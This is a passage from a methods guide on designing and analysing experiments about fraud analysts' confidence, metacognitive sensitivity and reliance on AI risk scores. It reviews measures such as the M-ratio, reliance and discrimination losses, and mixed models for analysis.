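One hundred decisions per arm are too few for a firm conclusion. The areas for arms A and B have standard errors of about 0.05 and 0.06, even if every decision is independent. If the arms did not differ, a gap at least as large as the one between these areas would still arise about 6% of the time.

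Unequal costs can also make the area misleading in fraud reviews. In the score arm of the second fraud experiment, analysts were right about 91% of the payments they approved but only 42% of those they declined, which is reasonable when missed frauds are expensive. Suppose an analyst with these results reported 91% confidence for every approval and 42% for every decline. The area would be 0.74, higher than in arm A, although the analyst could not tell a good approval from a bad one. An arm could therefore have a larger area just because its analysts declined more doubtful payments. The experimenter should also calculate the area separately for approvals and declines, which in this example would give 0.5 for each.

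### Meta-d′ and M-ratio

The area usually rises with performance. Guggenmos explains that when people have to guess, even someone with perfect insight cannot know which guesses will turn out to be right. Harder tasks involve more guessing, so confidence separates correct decisions from errors less well. For a two-choice task with equally common answers and no preference for either, a standard model of decisions predicts these areas for someone who makes ideal use of the evidence when rating confidence:

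| Accuracy | Largest expected area |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.86 |

If a risk score raised accuracy from 60% to 75%, the area could therefore rise from 0.58 to 0.71 without any improvement in how well analysts used the evidence to judge their own decisions. Meta-d′ is an attempt to remove this effect. The calculation has four steps:

1. Calculate d′, which measures how well the decisions distinguish fraud from honest payments. If half of the payments in arm A are fraudulent and both kinds of error are equally common, the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is 25%, so d′ is about 1.35.
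2. Assume that each payment gives the analyst an impression of how suspicious it is, which varies according to a normal curve. The analyst declines if the impression is above a cut-off, and is more confident the further it is from the cut-off. Under this model, every value of d′ predicts a particular type 2 ROC curve.
3. Find the value of d′ that best predicts the curve from the actual confidence ratings. This value is meta-d′. It is about 1.4 in arms A and C, and about 0.3 in arm B.
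4. Divide meta-d′ by d′ to get the M-ratio, which is about 1 in arms A and C and about 0.2 in arm B.

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence ratings separate correct decisions from errors as well as the model predicts for that level of performance. A ratio of 0.2 suggests that most of the evidence behind the decisions did not affect the ratings.

Dividing meta-d′ by d′, which gives the M-ratio, corrects for task performance much better than subtracting d′ from meta-d′. Rahnev tested 17 measures of metacognition on data from six experiments and found that meta-d′, the area under the type 2 ROC curve and the other uncorrected measures rose steeply as the task became easier. Between the hardest and easiest conditions, the type 2 area rose by an average of 2.3 standard deviations, while the M-ratio fell by only 0.18. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ overcorrected, with a fall of 0.58. Using simulations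 and a database of experiments with 6,912 participants, Guggenmos also found that the M-ratio fell slightly as performance improved, while the difference fell sharply.

The M-ratio becomes unstable when d′ is small, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies every error. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, which corresponds to about 69% accuracy when both answers are equally common. The 69% figure is misleading for fraud reviews. Analysts in the second fraud experiment were 77% accurate with the data alone, but their true and false positive rates give a d′ of only about 0.85. In the first experiment, d′ was even lower, so M-ratios from either group of analysts would be hard to trust.

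Cases that vary in difficulty cause another problem. Suppose an analyst makes 50 easy decisions, with 90% accuracy and confidence, and 50 hard ones, with 60% accuracy and confidence. The type 2 area is 0.70, slightly above arm A's, even though the analyst cannot tell correct decisions from errors among cases of the same difficulty. Knowing which cases are hard is useful at work, but it inflates the M-ratio, which is meant to measure insight into one's own decisions. Rahnev therefore recommends using a single level of difficulty, which is impossible with real payments. An alternative measure, meta-noise, estimates how much random error enters the confidence ratings after the decision. It can allow for several levels of difficulty but needs custom modelling.

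### How many decisions these measures need

Rahnev and Guggenmos both tested reliability by calculating each person's result separately from two halves of the data and correlating the two. Guggenmos found that the correlation for M-ratio was at most 0.6 in studies with fewer than 400 trials. Across the 17 measures, Rahnev found an average correlation of 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100, the latter much higher than Guggenmos found. Rahnev attributes the disagreement to Guggenmos's analysis having included many experiments that mixed conditions. Fraud reviews also mix cases, so Guggenmos's lower figures are probably the better guide.

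Results from different days agree much less. In the one dataset Rahnev could use for this test, the reliability of the M-ratio was 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400. Average confidence had a reliability above 0.86 even with 50 trials. People evidently have stable habits in how high they rate their confidence, but the M-ratio is a poor basis for deciding which analysts can tell when they are likely to be wrong.

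An experiment that compares arms needs less data than one that ranks individuals, because errors in individual results partly average out. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing conditions within people and at least 400 for studying differences between them. Guggenmos recommends at least 400 and a task on which people are right about 80% of the time. In the second fraud experiment, each analyst reviewed about 167 payments per arm, but only about 25 were fraudulent, so even d′ would be imprecise for one analyst.

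Guggenmos also found that the M-ratio was more reliable in studies where people gave their decision and confidence together (0.83) than in studies where they rated confidence separately (0.51), but other differences between the studies may explain this. The finding does not justify combining the two questions in a fraud experiment, because doing so can make the decisions worse.

### When the model supplies part of the evidence

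Most research on the M-ratio uses tasks such as judging which letter is more common in a display, where people base both their decision and their confidence rating on what they see. When analysts have a risk score, some of their evidence comes from the model, which changes what the measures mean.

Suppose a model recommends a decision on each alert and states the probability that it is right, and an analyst copies both. If the model's output matches the results in arm A, the analyst has perfect calibration, an area of 0.69 and an M-ratio of about 1 without judging any payments. The measures describe the analyst and the model together. That combined result is the relevant one for a merchant who wants to know which decisions to recheck, but it gives little evidence of whether the analyst would notice when a new type of fraud makes the model unreliable.

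To see what the analyst contributes, the experimenter can group payments with almost the same score and compare confidence in correct and incorrect decisions within each group. An analyst who copies the model will give every payment in a group the same confidence rating, so the area under the ROC curve for that group will be 0.5. If the area is clearly higher, the analyst's confidence contains information that the score doesn't. This comparison needs many decisions, because it divides the errors in each arm into small groups.

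A score can also lower the M-ratio without making analysts' confidence less informative. Suppose analysts working from the data alone have a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 1. The score raises their d′ to 1.35, but they still base their confidence on their own reading of the payment. If meta-d′ stays at 1, the M-ratio falls from 1 to 0.74.

The ratio can exceed 1 if evidence arrives after the decision. For example, an analyst may approve a payment, then see a score of 610 and become much less confident. The confidence rating then reflects information that the analyst did not have when deciding. In a staged reveal, the experimenter should therefore pair each confidence rating with the decision made at the same stage. Rahnev warns that a ratio above or below 1 does not always mean that information was gained or lost between the decision and the rating, since mixed difficulty and other factors can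 also move the ratio away from 1.

For most experiments with risk scores, overconfidence and the type 2 area are the better main measures to report alongside accuracy. They are easy to calculate, work with continuous ratings, and keep a clear meaning even if some of the confidence comes from the model. The M-ratio is a useful additional check when performance differs between arms and there are enough decisions to estimate the ratio.

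### People who overestimate their results with AI

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. In the first study, all 246 participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once per question. On average, they answered 13.0 questions correctly but thought they had got 16.5 right. Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their results slightly more.

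The second study, with 452 participants, added a group without AI and promised extra money for accurate estimates.

| Second study | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Mean confidence when right (0 to 100) | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Mean confidence when wrong (0 to 100) | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| Type 2 area | 0.62 | 0.61 |

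Fernandes and colleagues conclude that AI improves people's performance but leads them to overestimate it. Their second study does not support the claim that AI increased the overestimation. Performance and estimates both rose by about 3.5 questions with AI, so people overestimated by about as much without it. In the first study, AI users did overestimate more than participants in earlier research who had worked without AI.

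The confidence ratings for individual questions also do not show greater overconfidence with AI. They imply a mean of about 85 with AI and 75 without it, while accuracy was 67% and 49%. If the slider measured probability, overconfidence was about 27 points without AI and 18 with it. But the slider's ends were marked "unsure" and "certain", so a rating of 85 may not have meant an 85% chance of being right.

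The type 2 area normally rises with performance, so people with AI should have been better at recognising their errors, but they were not. With AI, they may have used the available evidence less well when judging their answers. The M-ratio cannot be used to check this because the questions had more than two possible answers.

In the first study, the confidence ratings of 36 of the 246 participants did not distinguish correct answers from errors, and Fernandes and colleagues call these ratings effectively random or worse. That conclusion is too strong, because each participant answered only 20 questions. If everyone had a true area under the curve of 0.62, the standard error for one person would be about 0.13. Chance alone would then put roughly one participant in six below 0.5, which is close to the observed number.

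In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) found clearer evidence that support can worsen calibration. Participants made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of help remembering and judging information. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who had no help. Help with judgment led to overconfidence, while help with both memory and judgment led to underconfidence.

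People can become underconfident even as their confidence rises, for example if support raises their accuracy from 60% to 85% but their confidence only from 60% to 75%. The results of Cheatle and Banks are a reason not to assume that AI always shifts calibration in the same direction. A risk score mainly supports judgment, so overconfidence is the more obvious danger for fraud analysts, but a screen that also gathers facts from past cases could make them underconfident.

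In eight experiments with 2,440 online participants, *Harder Than You Think* found that people were better calibrated when help came after a delay or when they had to actively choose it. An experiment that makes analysts request the score or wait for it could therefore find less overconfidence than they would show if the score appeared immediately.

### Explanations that reduced overconfidence

The best evidence that explanations can improve calibration comes from two experiments with professionals. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning how a model works changes people's confidence in their own ability. Participants could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI without seeing its answer. Half of them first saw three worked examples and plots of SHAP values, which showed how each feature generally affected the model's predictions.

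In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents each predicted the listing prices of four apartments, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real price. The ten agents with the most correct predictions won 50 euros. In the second, finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans. Across the sample, half of the loans had ended in default. The researchers analysed data from 152 participants after excluding inattentive ones.

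| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estate agents: expected share correct | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Estate agents: actual share correct | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Estate agents: overconfidence (points) | 43.3 | 29.3 |
| Finance professionals: overconfidence (points) | 11.8 | 4.2 |

Overconfidence fell significantly in both experiments. Among the estate agents, the drop came mainly from lower confidence, since their predictions did not improve significantly (p = 0.22). Their expectations of the AI's performance did not change significantly, so they had not simply concluded that the task was hard for everyone.

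The explanations also led people to delegate more. Estate agents delegated 54% of apartments instead of 41%, and the average error across all apartments, including delegated ones, fell by 45%. Finance professionals delegated 59% of loans instead of 54%, and the share of correct predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

Lower confidence alone could have made people delegate more, but choosing the right cases to delegate requires knowing which ones are difficult. To test whether people knew this, von Zahn and colleagues divided the loans by how well an earlier group of participants had judged them without AI. One set contained loans that at least 70% of that group had judged correctly.

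| | Easier loans | Harder loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the earlier group | 80.5% | 46.2% |
| Confidence without explanation | 69.8% | 67.5% |
| Confidence with explanation | 66.2% | 61.0% |

Explanations widened the difference in confidence between easier and harder loans from 2.3 points to 5.2. This is a small improvement, given that accuracy differed by 34 points. People who saw explanations were also more underconfident about the easier loans. If their accuracy stayed close to the earlier group's, they were about 14 points underconfident on easier loans and 15 points overconfident on harder ones. Their overall overconfidence was low because these errors largely cancelled out.

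The comparison also does not measure metacognitive sensitivity directly, because it shows whether people were less confident about loans that others found hard, not whether they recognised their own mistakes. The researchers had 30 ratings per person and the true outcomes, so they could also have reported the type 2 area.

It is still unclear why confidence fell. Von Zahn and colleagues found that it fell mainly among people who saw little similarity between the AI's reasoning and their own, and suggest that the contrast made them notice gaps in their knowledge. But they measured this similarity after people had seen the explanations, and compared each subgroup with the whole control group, so people who saw little similarity may have been less confident to begin with. The experiments also had no placebo explanation, so a page of complicated plots might have made people more cautious whatever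 the plots showed.

The professionals in these experiments learned about the model in general before the task and never saw its predictions while deciding. A fraud analyst, by contrast, sees a score and an explanation of it for every payment, and both can make the analyst more confident. The results support showing analysts how the model works during training, then testing whether this makes them less overconfident. They do not show that a feature attribution beside each score would have the same effect.

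## Telling reliance apart from confidence and performance

Suppose an analyst and a model judge the same 100 payments, and each answers either "fraud" or "honest".

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 60 | 10 |
| Analyst wrong | 20 | 10 |

Alone, the analyst gets 70 of 100 payments right and the model gets 80. Suppose the analyst sees the model's answer after each decision but never changes a decision. Accuracy stays at 70%, but confidence may rise, and part of that rise is justified. The two agree on 70 payments and are right about 60 of them, so the analyst has an 86% chance of being right when the model agrees and a 33% chance when it disagrees. An analyst who raises their confidence from 70% to 86% after agreement, but leaves it at 70% after disagreement, will have an average confidence of 81%.

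Confidence has then risen by 11 points with no gain in accuracy, but the model has not changed any of the analyst's decisions. The analyst's mistake is to ignore the model, although the results could easily be mistaken for automation bias. Cohen and colleagues found that confidence rose after explanations while accuracy stayed flat, and that result alone is therefore not evidence of automation bias.

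### The same reliance with different skill

Now suppose that two groups of analysts can change their answers. Both keep their answers when the model agrees and follow the model in 20 of the 30 disagreements. One group chooses those 20 at random. It gets right two-thirds of the 20 payments where only the model was right and one-third of the 10 where only the analyst was right, for a total of about 77 correct decisions. The other group chooses perfectly and gets 90 right. A group that chose as badly as possible would get 70 right.

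Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the general rule for yes-or-no decisions. If a model is right 70% of the time and people follow it in 70% of cases, their accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. For people who can't tell correct advice from wrong advice, the expected accuracy is:

Accuracy = A × M + (1 − A) × (1 − M)

Here A is the share of cases in which people follow the model, and M is the model's accuracy. With A and M both at 70%, the result is 58%.

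The formula gives an accuracy of 74% for people who agree 90% of the time with a model that is 80% accurate. The group that chose at random agreed with its model equally often but was 77% accurate, because it overruled the model only where its own judgment differed, and that judgment carried some information about the right answer. Beating the formula therefore doesn't show that people can evaluate advice.

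### Which measures need a first answer

The table applies six measures to the two groups.

| Measure | Random choice | Perfect choice | Needs a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: final decisions that match the model, out of all decisions | 90% | 90% | No |
| Switching after disagreement: changes to the model's answer, out of all disagreements | 67% | 67% | Yes |
| Agreement with correct advice: final decisions that match the model, out of cases where it is right | 92% | 100% | No |
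| Recovery from wrong advice: correct final decisions, out of cases where the model is wrong | 17% | 50% | No |
| Switching to correct advice: changes to the model's answer, out of cases where only the model was right | 67% | 100% | Yes |
| Resisting wrong advice: correct first answers kept, out of cases where only the analyst was right | 33% | 100% | Yes |

The last two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Both exclude cases in which the person's first answer matches the advice, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the model or on themselves. This exclusion matters for the group that chose perfectly, which recovered from only half of the model's errors. On the other ten payments the model got wrong, the group's first answer was also wrong, so the advice did not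 turn any correct answer into a wrong one.

Researchers disagree on what to call these outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which collected a first answer in at least one experiment. One common definition counts the ten payments that both the analyst and the model got wrong as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' definition excludes them. The group that chose perfectly therefore has ten cases of over-reliance under the first definition and none under the second.

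Studies also use different denominators. The group that chose at random switched from a correct first answer to wrong advice in about 7 cases. That is 67% of the 10 cases in which only the analyst was right, but 22% of all 30 disagreements, the denominator Raees and Papangelis use. Reports should include the counts so that readers can calculate either figure.

Asking analysts for a first answer before they see the score can influence how they use it. An experimenter who doesn't ask for one can use the data-only arm as the comparison, as long as both arms use the same payments. This comparison shows how often analysts would have been wrong without the score, but not which individual decisions the score changed.

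### Do explanations help people judge advice?

An explanation can make people follow a model more often without helping them notice its mistakes. Comparing how often people switch to the model's advice when it is correct and when it is wrong helps separate these two effects. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 online participants judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an AI's answer. About half of the participants also saw a LIME explanation that highlighted influential words. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them.

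| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| Difference (points) | 1.5 | 8.3 |

People resisted wrong advice 72% of the time and correct advice almost as often, so they were mostly reluctant to switch. Schemmer and colleagues instead read the 72% in the first column as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

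With explanations, people switched to correct advice more often (p = 0.05), while the change for wrong advice was not significant (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations did more than increase switching in general. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap in switching between correct and wrong advice widened by about 7 points and the published test results imply a standard error of about 6. The effect on confidence is unclear, because the text reports a larger rise with explanations and the results table shows a smaller one.

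Other experiments suggest that explanations can make people more willing to follow advice, whether or not it is correct. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only listed features. But people who saw examples also resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons. The effect on following advice did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice in either comparison, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell them apart.

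The law-test experiment by Cohen and colleagues is a clearer success because both measures improved. With explanations from a language model, agreement with correct answers was 89.2% instead of 62.5%, and recovery from wrong answers was 47.5% instead of 27.5%.

### When a risk score counts as wrong

These experiments gave people a definite answer to accept or reject. The merchant's system gives the phone order a score of 560 but doesn't recommend whether to approve it, so the experimenter has to choose a threshold below which a score counts as advice to approve. Suppose the order is fraudulent and the analyst approves it. If the threshold is 580, the analyst has followed wrong advice, but if it is 540, the analyst has ignored correct advice.

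The choice can change the results of a whole experiment. Suppose analysts make these decisions about the 1,000 payments from the earlier invented example:

| Score | Frauds | Frauds declined | Honest payments | Honest payments declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500–539 | 20 | 5 | 480 | 30 |
| 540–579 | 30 | 15 | 270 | 60 |
| 580–617 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 50 |

The measures of reliance then depend on the threshold, although the decisions are the same:

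| | Decline from 540 | Decline from 580 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments with wrong advice | 390 | 150 |
| Agreement with all advice | 66% | 81% |
| Wrong advice followed | 32% | 53% |
| Correct advice followed | 88% | 86% |

The experimenter should base the threshold on the costs, fix it in advance, and use it in every arm. Otherwise, an experimenter who hoped to find automation bias could pick 580 after seeing the data. For this merchant, 580 is the right choice, because only payments in the top group are worth declining. Results at other thresholds can show how much the conclusion depends on this choice.

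If analysts estimate the probability of fraud before and after seeing a probability from the model, no threshold is necessary. The experimenter can calculate the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

An analyst who moves from 10% to 20% when the model's estimate is 30% has moved half of the way to that estimate, so the weight of the advice is 0.5. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give 2.) The weight shows how far the analyst moved, but not whether moving was wise. The merchant's raw score isn't a probability, so the weight can't be calculated from it.

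### What would show automation bias

A test for automation bias has to include cases where the model is wrong, and compare analysts' errors on those cases with the errors they would have made alone. In the 100-payment example, the model is wrong on 20 payments. Analysts working alone make 10 errors on these, and the group that follows the model at random makes about 17. Only the 7 extra errors can be due to the advice. The same group corrects about 13 of its own errors on the other 80 payments, so advice can mislead people in some cases and still improve their overall performance.

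The test should cover misleading low scores as well as misleading high ones. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, found that people with an imperfect automated aid made errors of both omission and commission. In fraud review, an analyst would make an omission error by missing a fraud because its score is low, and a commission error by declining an honest payment because its score is high.

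Extra errors do not show why people followed the advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines automation bias broadly as a tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. The narrower claim, that people follow advice because it comes from a machine, needs more evidence. In three experiments reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc), participants overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. Their prejudices, rather than deference to a machine, may explain that pattern.

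An experimenter can test whether analysts follow advice because it comes from a model by randomly describing the same advice, with the same stated accuracy, as coming from either a model or an experienced colleague. If analysts follow wrong advice equally often in both cases, they are not following it because it comes from a model.

Following wrong advice every time can be sensible. If analysts have no way to tell the 30 disagreements apart, their best strategy is to follow the model in all of them, since it is right in 20. They will then repeat all 20 of the model's errors, when working alone they would have made only 10 errors on those payments, but they will get 80 payments right overall instead of 70. To call this a bias, the experimenter has to show that the information on the screen would have allowed a better choice.

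### Separating two kinds of loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, treats the person's first answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations, and the final decision as a choice between them. It defines the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when the two differ.

The baseline is the expected result of always following whichever source is better overall. In the 100-payment example, that source is the model, so the baseline is 80 correct decisions. The benchmark is the best expected result from choosing between the two sources case by case, using everything on the screen. If the screen contains enough information to choose correctly every time, the benchmark is 90, because neither source is right about the last ten payments. Choosing case by case can therefore add at most 10 correct decisions.

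The framework then asks how well an ideal decision-maker could do if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. With R for the benchmark, R∅ for the baseline, Rᵐ for this restricted result and B for the participants' actual result, the two losses are:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R∅), the cost of following the AI too much or too little
- Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R∅), the cost of following it in the wrong cases

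| How analysts handle the 30 disagreements | Correct decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model in 20, chosen perfectly | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the model in 20, chosen at random | 76.7 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Follow the model in 25, chosen at random | 78.3 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Always follow the model | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Never follow the model | 70 | 2 | 0 |

Analysts who follow the model in 20 cases chosen at random have the ideal level of reliance, but they do worse than analysts who rely on it too much by always following it. Getting people to the ideal level can make their decisions worse if they can't tell which advice to reject.

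The framework changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with law-test questions. Explanations had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely too much on the AI. The new analysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Telling people how accurate the AI is overall would do little to reduce this loss, because they need to know when the AI is likely to fail.

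In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two barely improved on the AI alone. Participants therefore had almost no chance to show they could add anything. An experimenter can check for this problem in a pilot by collecting analysts' answers without the score and calculating the baseline and benchmark.

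### Objections to the benchmark

The benchmark requires an estimate of how likely each source is to be right in each case. If a program memorises the outcomes of unique cases, the benchmark and the discrimination loss are both too high. The main published results use this benchmark, which is an upper bound. Guo, Wu and colleagues also calculated a lower bound from groups of similar cases, and report that their conclusions held. Experimenters using tabular data should report both bounds.

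Dividing by the difference between benchmark and baseline can also exaggerate small losses. Suppose 15 of the 30 disagreements involve a new card, and the model is right about 13 of them. The other 15 involve an old card, and it is right about 7. If analysts can see no other useful difference between the payments, they should follow the model for new cards and their own judgment for old ones, which gives 60 + 13 + 8 = 81 correct decisions. Analysts who always follow the model get 80. They get only one fewer payment right, but their reliance loss is 1, the same as in the table, where they got ten fewer right. Researchers should therefore also report the losses in payments or dollars.

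The card example also addresses the objection that following a wrong prediction can be reasonable. Two of the 15 recommendations about new cards are wrong, but an analyst who follows all 15 has made the best choice available. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which would count those two decisions as mistakes, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following the AI was likely to give a better result. The framework compares expected results, so it uses the second standard.

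*In Search of Verifiability* also shows that outcome-graded reliance can miss large differences in performance. In its hypothetical example, two people sort images into 1,000 classes and can always tell when the AI is wrong. Both follow the AI only when it is right, but one is much better at finding the correct class without it, so their overall accuracies are 82% and 55%. This can't happen with yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. But an analyst who can also escalate has more than one way to reject advice.

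The paper suggests that researchers either use the strategy-graded definition or drop the term "appropriate reliance" and focus on overall performance. Overall performance is enough for a merchant choosing between two finished screens, but a designer who wants to improve a screen also needs to know whether analysts follow the model too often or in the wrong cases.

### What each source of information adds

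The original framework covers only a choice between two recommendations, so it can't use a continuous risk score directly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, remove this restriction. They measure how much any piece of information V could improve on decisions D that people have already made:

Added value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

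R is again the best expected result achievable with the information in brackets. V can be the score itself, so the experimenter does not need a threshold. A small value means either that V is only weakly predictive of the outcome or that people's decisions already reflect it. When the costs of errors are uncertain, the researchers check the result across all proper scoring rules.

In the 100-payment example, if the error rates are the same for both kinds of answer, combining the analyst's answers with the model's gives at most 80 correct decisions. That is 10 more than the analyst gets alone but no more than the model gets alone, because the best response to a disagreement is still to follow the model. Using the analyst's confidence as well could raise this limit. Suppose the analyst is sure in 10 of the 30 disagreements and right in 8 of these, but right in only 2 of the other 20. Following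 the analyst when they are sure and the model when they aren't gives 60 + 8 + 18 = 86 correct decisions. An experimenter who looks only at average confidence would miss this, so analysing confidence separately for cases in which the analyst and the model disagree is worthwhile.

Guo and colleagues also turned the measure into an explanation called ILIV-SHAP. It shows how each feature affects the value that the prediction adds to the person's own judgment, rather than the prediction itself. In an online experiment, people who saw ILIV-SHAP alongside SHAP improved more over working alone than people who saw only SHAP or no explanation. Part of that gain may have come from having more to look at. People also improved more when the AI had more information that their own decisions had missed, which is a reason to measure that information before choosing a model.

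*ComplLLM* (2026) applies the idea to free text by training a language model to point out useful information that decision-makers have not used. For a fraud team, this could be a detail in a customer's message that is missing from the payment table. The detail could raise the benchmark if analysts would not otherwise see the message.

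## Analysing both outcomes and reading null results

An experiment may find a clear rise in confidence and no clear change in performance. The explanation may have made analysts surer without helping them, or it may have helped them but the experiment measured performance too roughly to show it. Separate significance tests on the two outcomes cannot settle which is true. The experimenter also needs to use a model that accounts for repeated reviews by the same people, and to decide in advance how small an effect is too small to matter.

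### Two outcomes, fixed in advance

The analysis plan should name one primary outcome for performance and one for confidence. For the merchant, these could be the cost-weighted loss per payment and the average stated probability of being right. Error rates, decision time, reliance and the type 2 area are then secondary outcomes, which the experimenter reports but does not use as the basis for the main conclusion. Testing ten unrelated measures at the 0.05 level gives a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant result even when there are no real effects.

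*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) describes a comparison of psychology articles that suggests how much a fixed plan matters. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of standard articles but in 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. The comparison cannot show how much of this gap comes from selective reporting.

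Whether two primary outcomes require a stricter significance level depends on the claim. If the experimenter will call the explanation effective when either outcome changes, each test should use a level of 0.025. If the outcomes address separate questions, and the experimenter will report both answers whatever the results, 0.05 for each test is reasonable.

The plan also has to specify when data collection ends. Analysts may take weeks to review their payments, and researchers may be tempted to check the results along the way and stop at the first p-value below 0.05. In a simulation by Patra and Jha with no true effect, 100 such checks produced a false positive in 37.6% of studies.

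### Why reviews are not independent

A thousand decisions by ten analysts provide less information about analysts in general than single decisions by 1,000 different people. Suppose two groups of ten analysts each review 100 payments per person. Average accuracy is 80%, and true accuracy varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Treating every decision as independent gives a standard error of 1.8 points for the difference between the groups, but the correct figure is 2.9. A test for that difference with an intended false-positive rate of 5% will then have an actual rate of 22%.

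Reusing cases causes a similar problem. If an explanation makes one fraudulent payment look harmless, it may mislead all 20 analysts who see it, producing 20 errors from a single case. Averaging each analyst's results before comparing the arms accounts for differences between analysts, but not for differences between cases. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that ignoring either source of variation can greatly increase the number of false positives, and suspect that many failed replications in psychology stem from this mistake.

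### Three models

A mixed model is a regression that also estimates how much analysts and cases vary. For the decision of analyst i on case j, a logistic version is:

logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × explanation + aᵢ + bᵢ × explanation + cⱼ + dⱼ × explanation

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. "Score" is 1 in every arm that shows the score, and "explanation" is 1 only in the arm that adds the explanation, so β₂ measures what the explanation contributes once analysts have the score. The term aᵢ stands for the analyst's general skill and cⱼ for how easy the case is. The terms bᵢ and dⱼ let the effect of the explanation vary between analysts and between cases. Without bᵢ, the model assumes that every analyst responds to the explanation in the same way, and its p-value is weak evidence about analysts who did not take part. The full model also needs terms that let the effect of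 the score vary in the same way, and a term for the case's position in the session to account for practice.

If β₂ is 0.2, the odds ratio is e^0.2 = 1.22, which would raise accuracy from 80% to 83% for a typical analyst and case. The change in average accuracy can be much smaller than the odds ratio would lead a reader to expect. In one experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, language models that learned from worked examples were right 36.4% of the time when the examples had no written explanations and 40.5% when they did. The odds ratio calculated from these percentages is 1.19, but the mixed model gave 1.86 because its odds ratio describes the change for a single case, and the cases differed greatly in difficulty. Experimenters should therefore use the mixed model to predict accuracy in each arm, average over analysts and cases, and report the difference in percentage points.

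For the cost-weighted loss, the experimenter can fit a linear model with the same terms and the loss in dollars as the outcome.

Confidence on a five-point scale calls for an ordinal model, with its own set of coefficients:

P(confidence ≤ k) = logit⁻¹(θₖ − β₁ × score − β₂ × explanation − aᵢ − bᵢ × explanation − cⱼ − dⱼ × explanation)

The values θ₁ to θ₄ are the cut-offs between neighbouring answers, and a positive β₂ moves answers up the scale. Unlike an average, the model does not assume equal steps between ratings, but it does assume that the explanation multiplies the odds of answering above each cut-off by the same factor. That would be wrong if explanations turned many 4s into 5s but left the 1s and 2s unchanged. If analysts state their confidence as a percentage, a linear model is simpler.

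A third model shows whether confidence rises for the right decisions. It compares the arm with the score alone and the arm with the explanation:

P(confidence ≤ k) = logit⁻¹(θₖ − γ × correct − β × explanation − δ × correct × explanation − aᵢ − bᵢ × explanation − cⱼ − dⱼ × explanation)

"Correct" is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error. The explanation's effect on confidence is β for errors and β + δ for correct decisions. If β is positive and δ is zero, confidence rises equally for both. If δ is negative, confidence rises more, or falls less, for errors than for correct decisions, and analysts become worse at recognising their mistakes.

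With this coding, β measures the change in confidence among wrong judgments, and a positive interaction δ means that confidence rose more among correct ones. Lukassen and colleagues instead take a positive interaction as a sign that confidence rises even among wrong judgments. In their first experiment, the language models' mean confidence in wrong judgments went from 3.46 with the plain data to 3.90 with SHAP values, error statistics and text. The published averages imply that confidence in correct judgments went from about 3.10 to 3.95. The models had been less confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and this gap closed with the extra material. Lukassen and colleagues present the significant interaction as a warning, but it probably reflects a small improvement.

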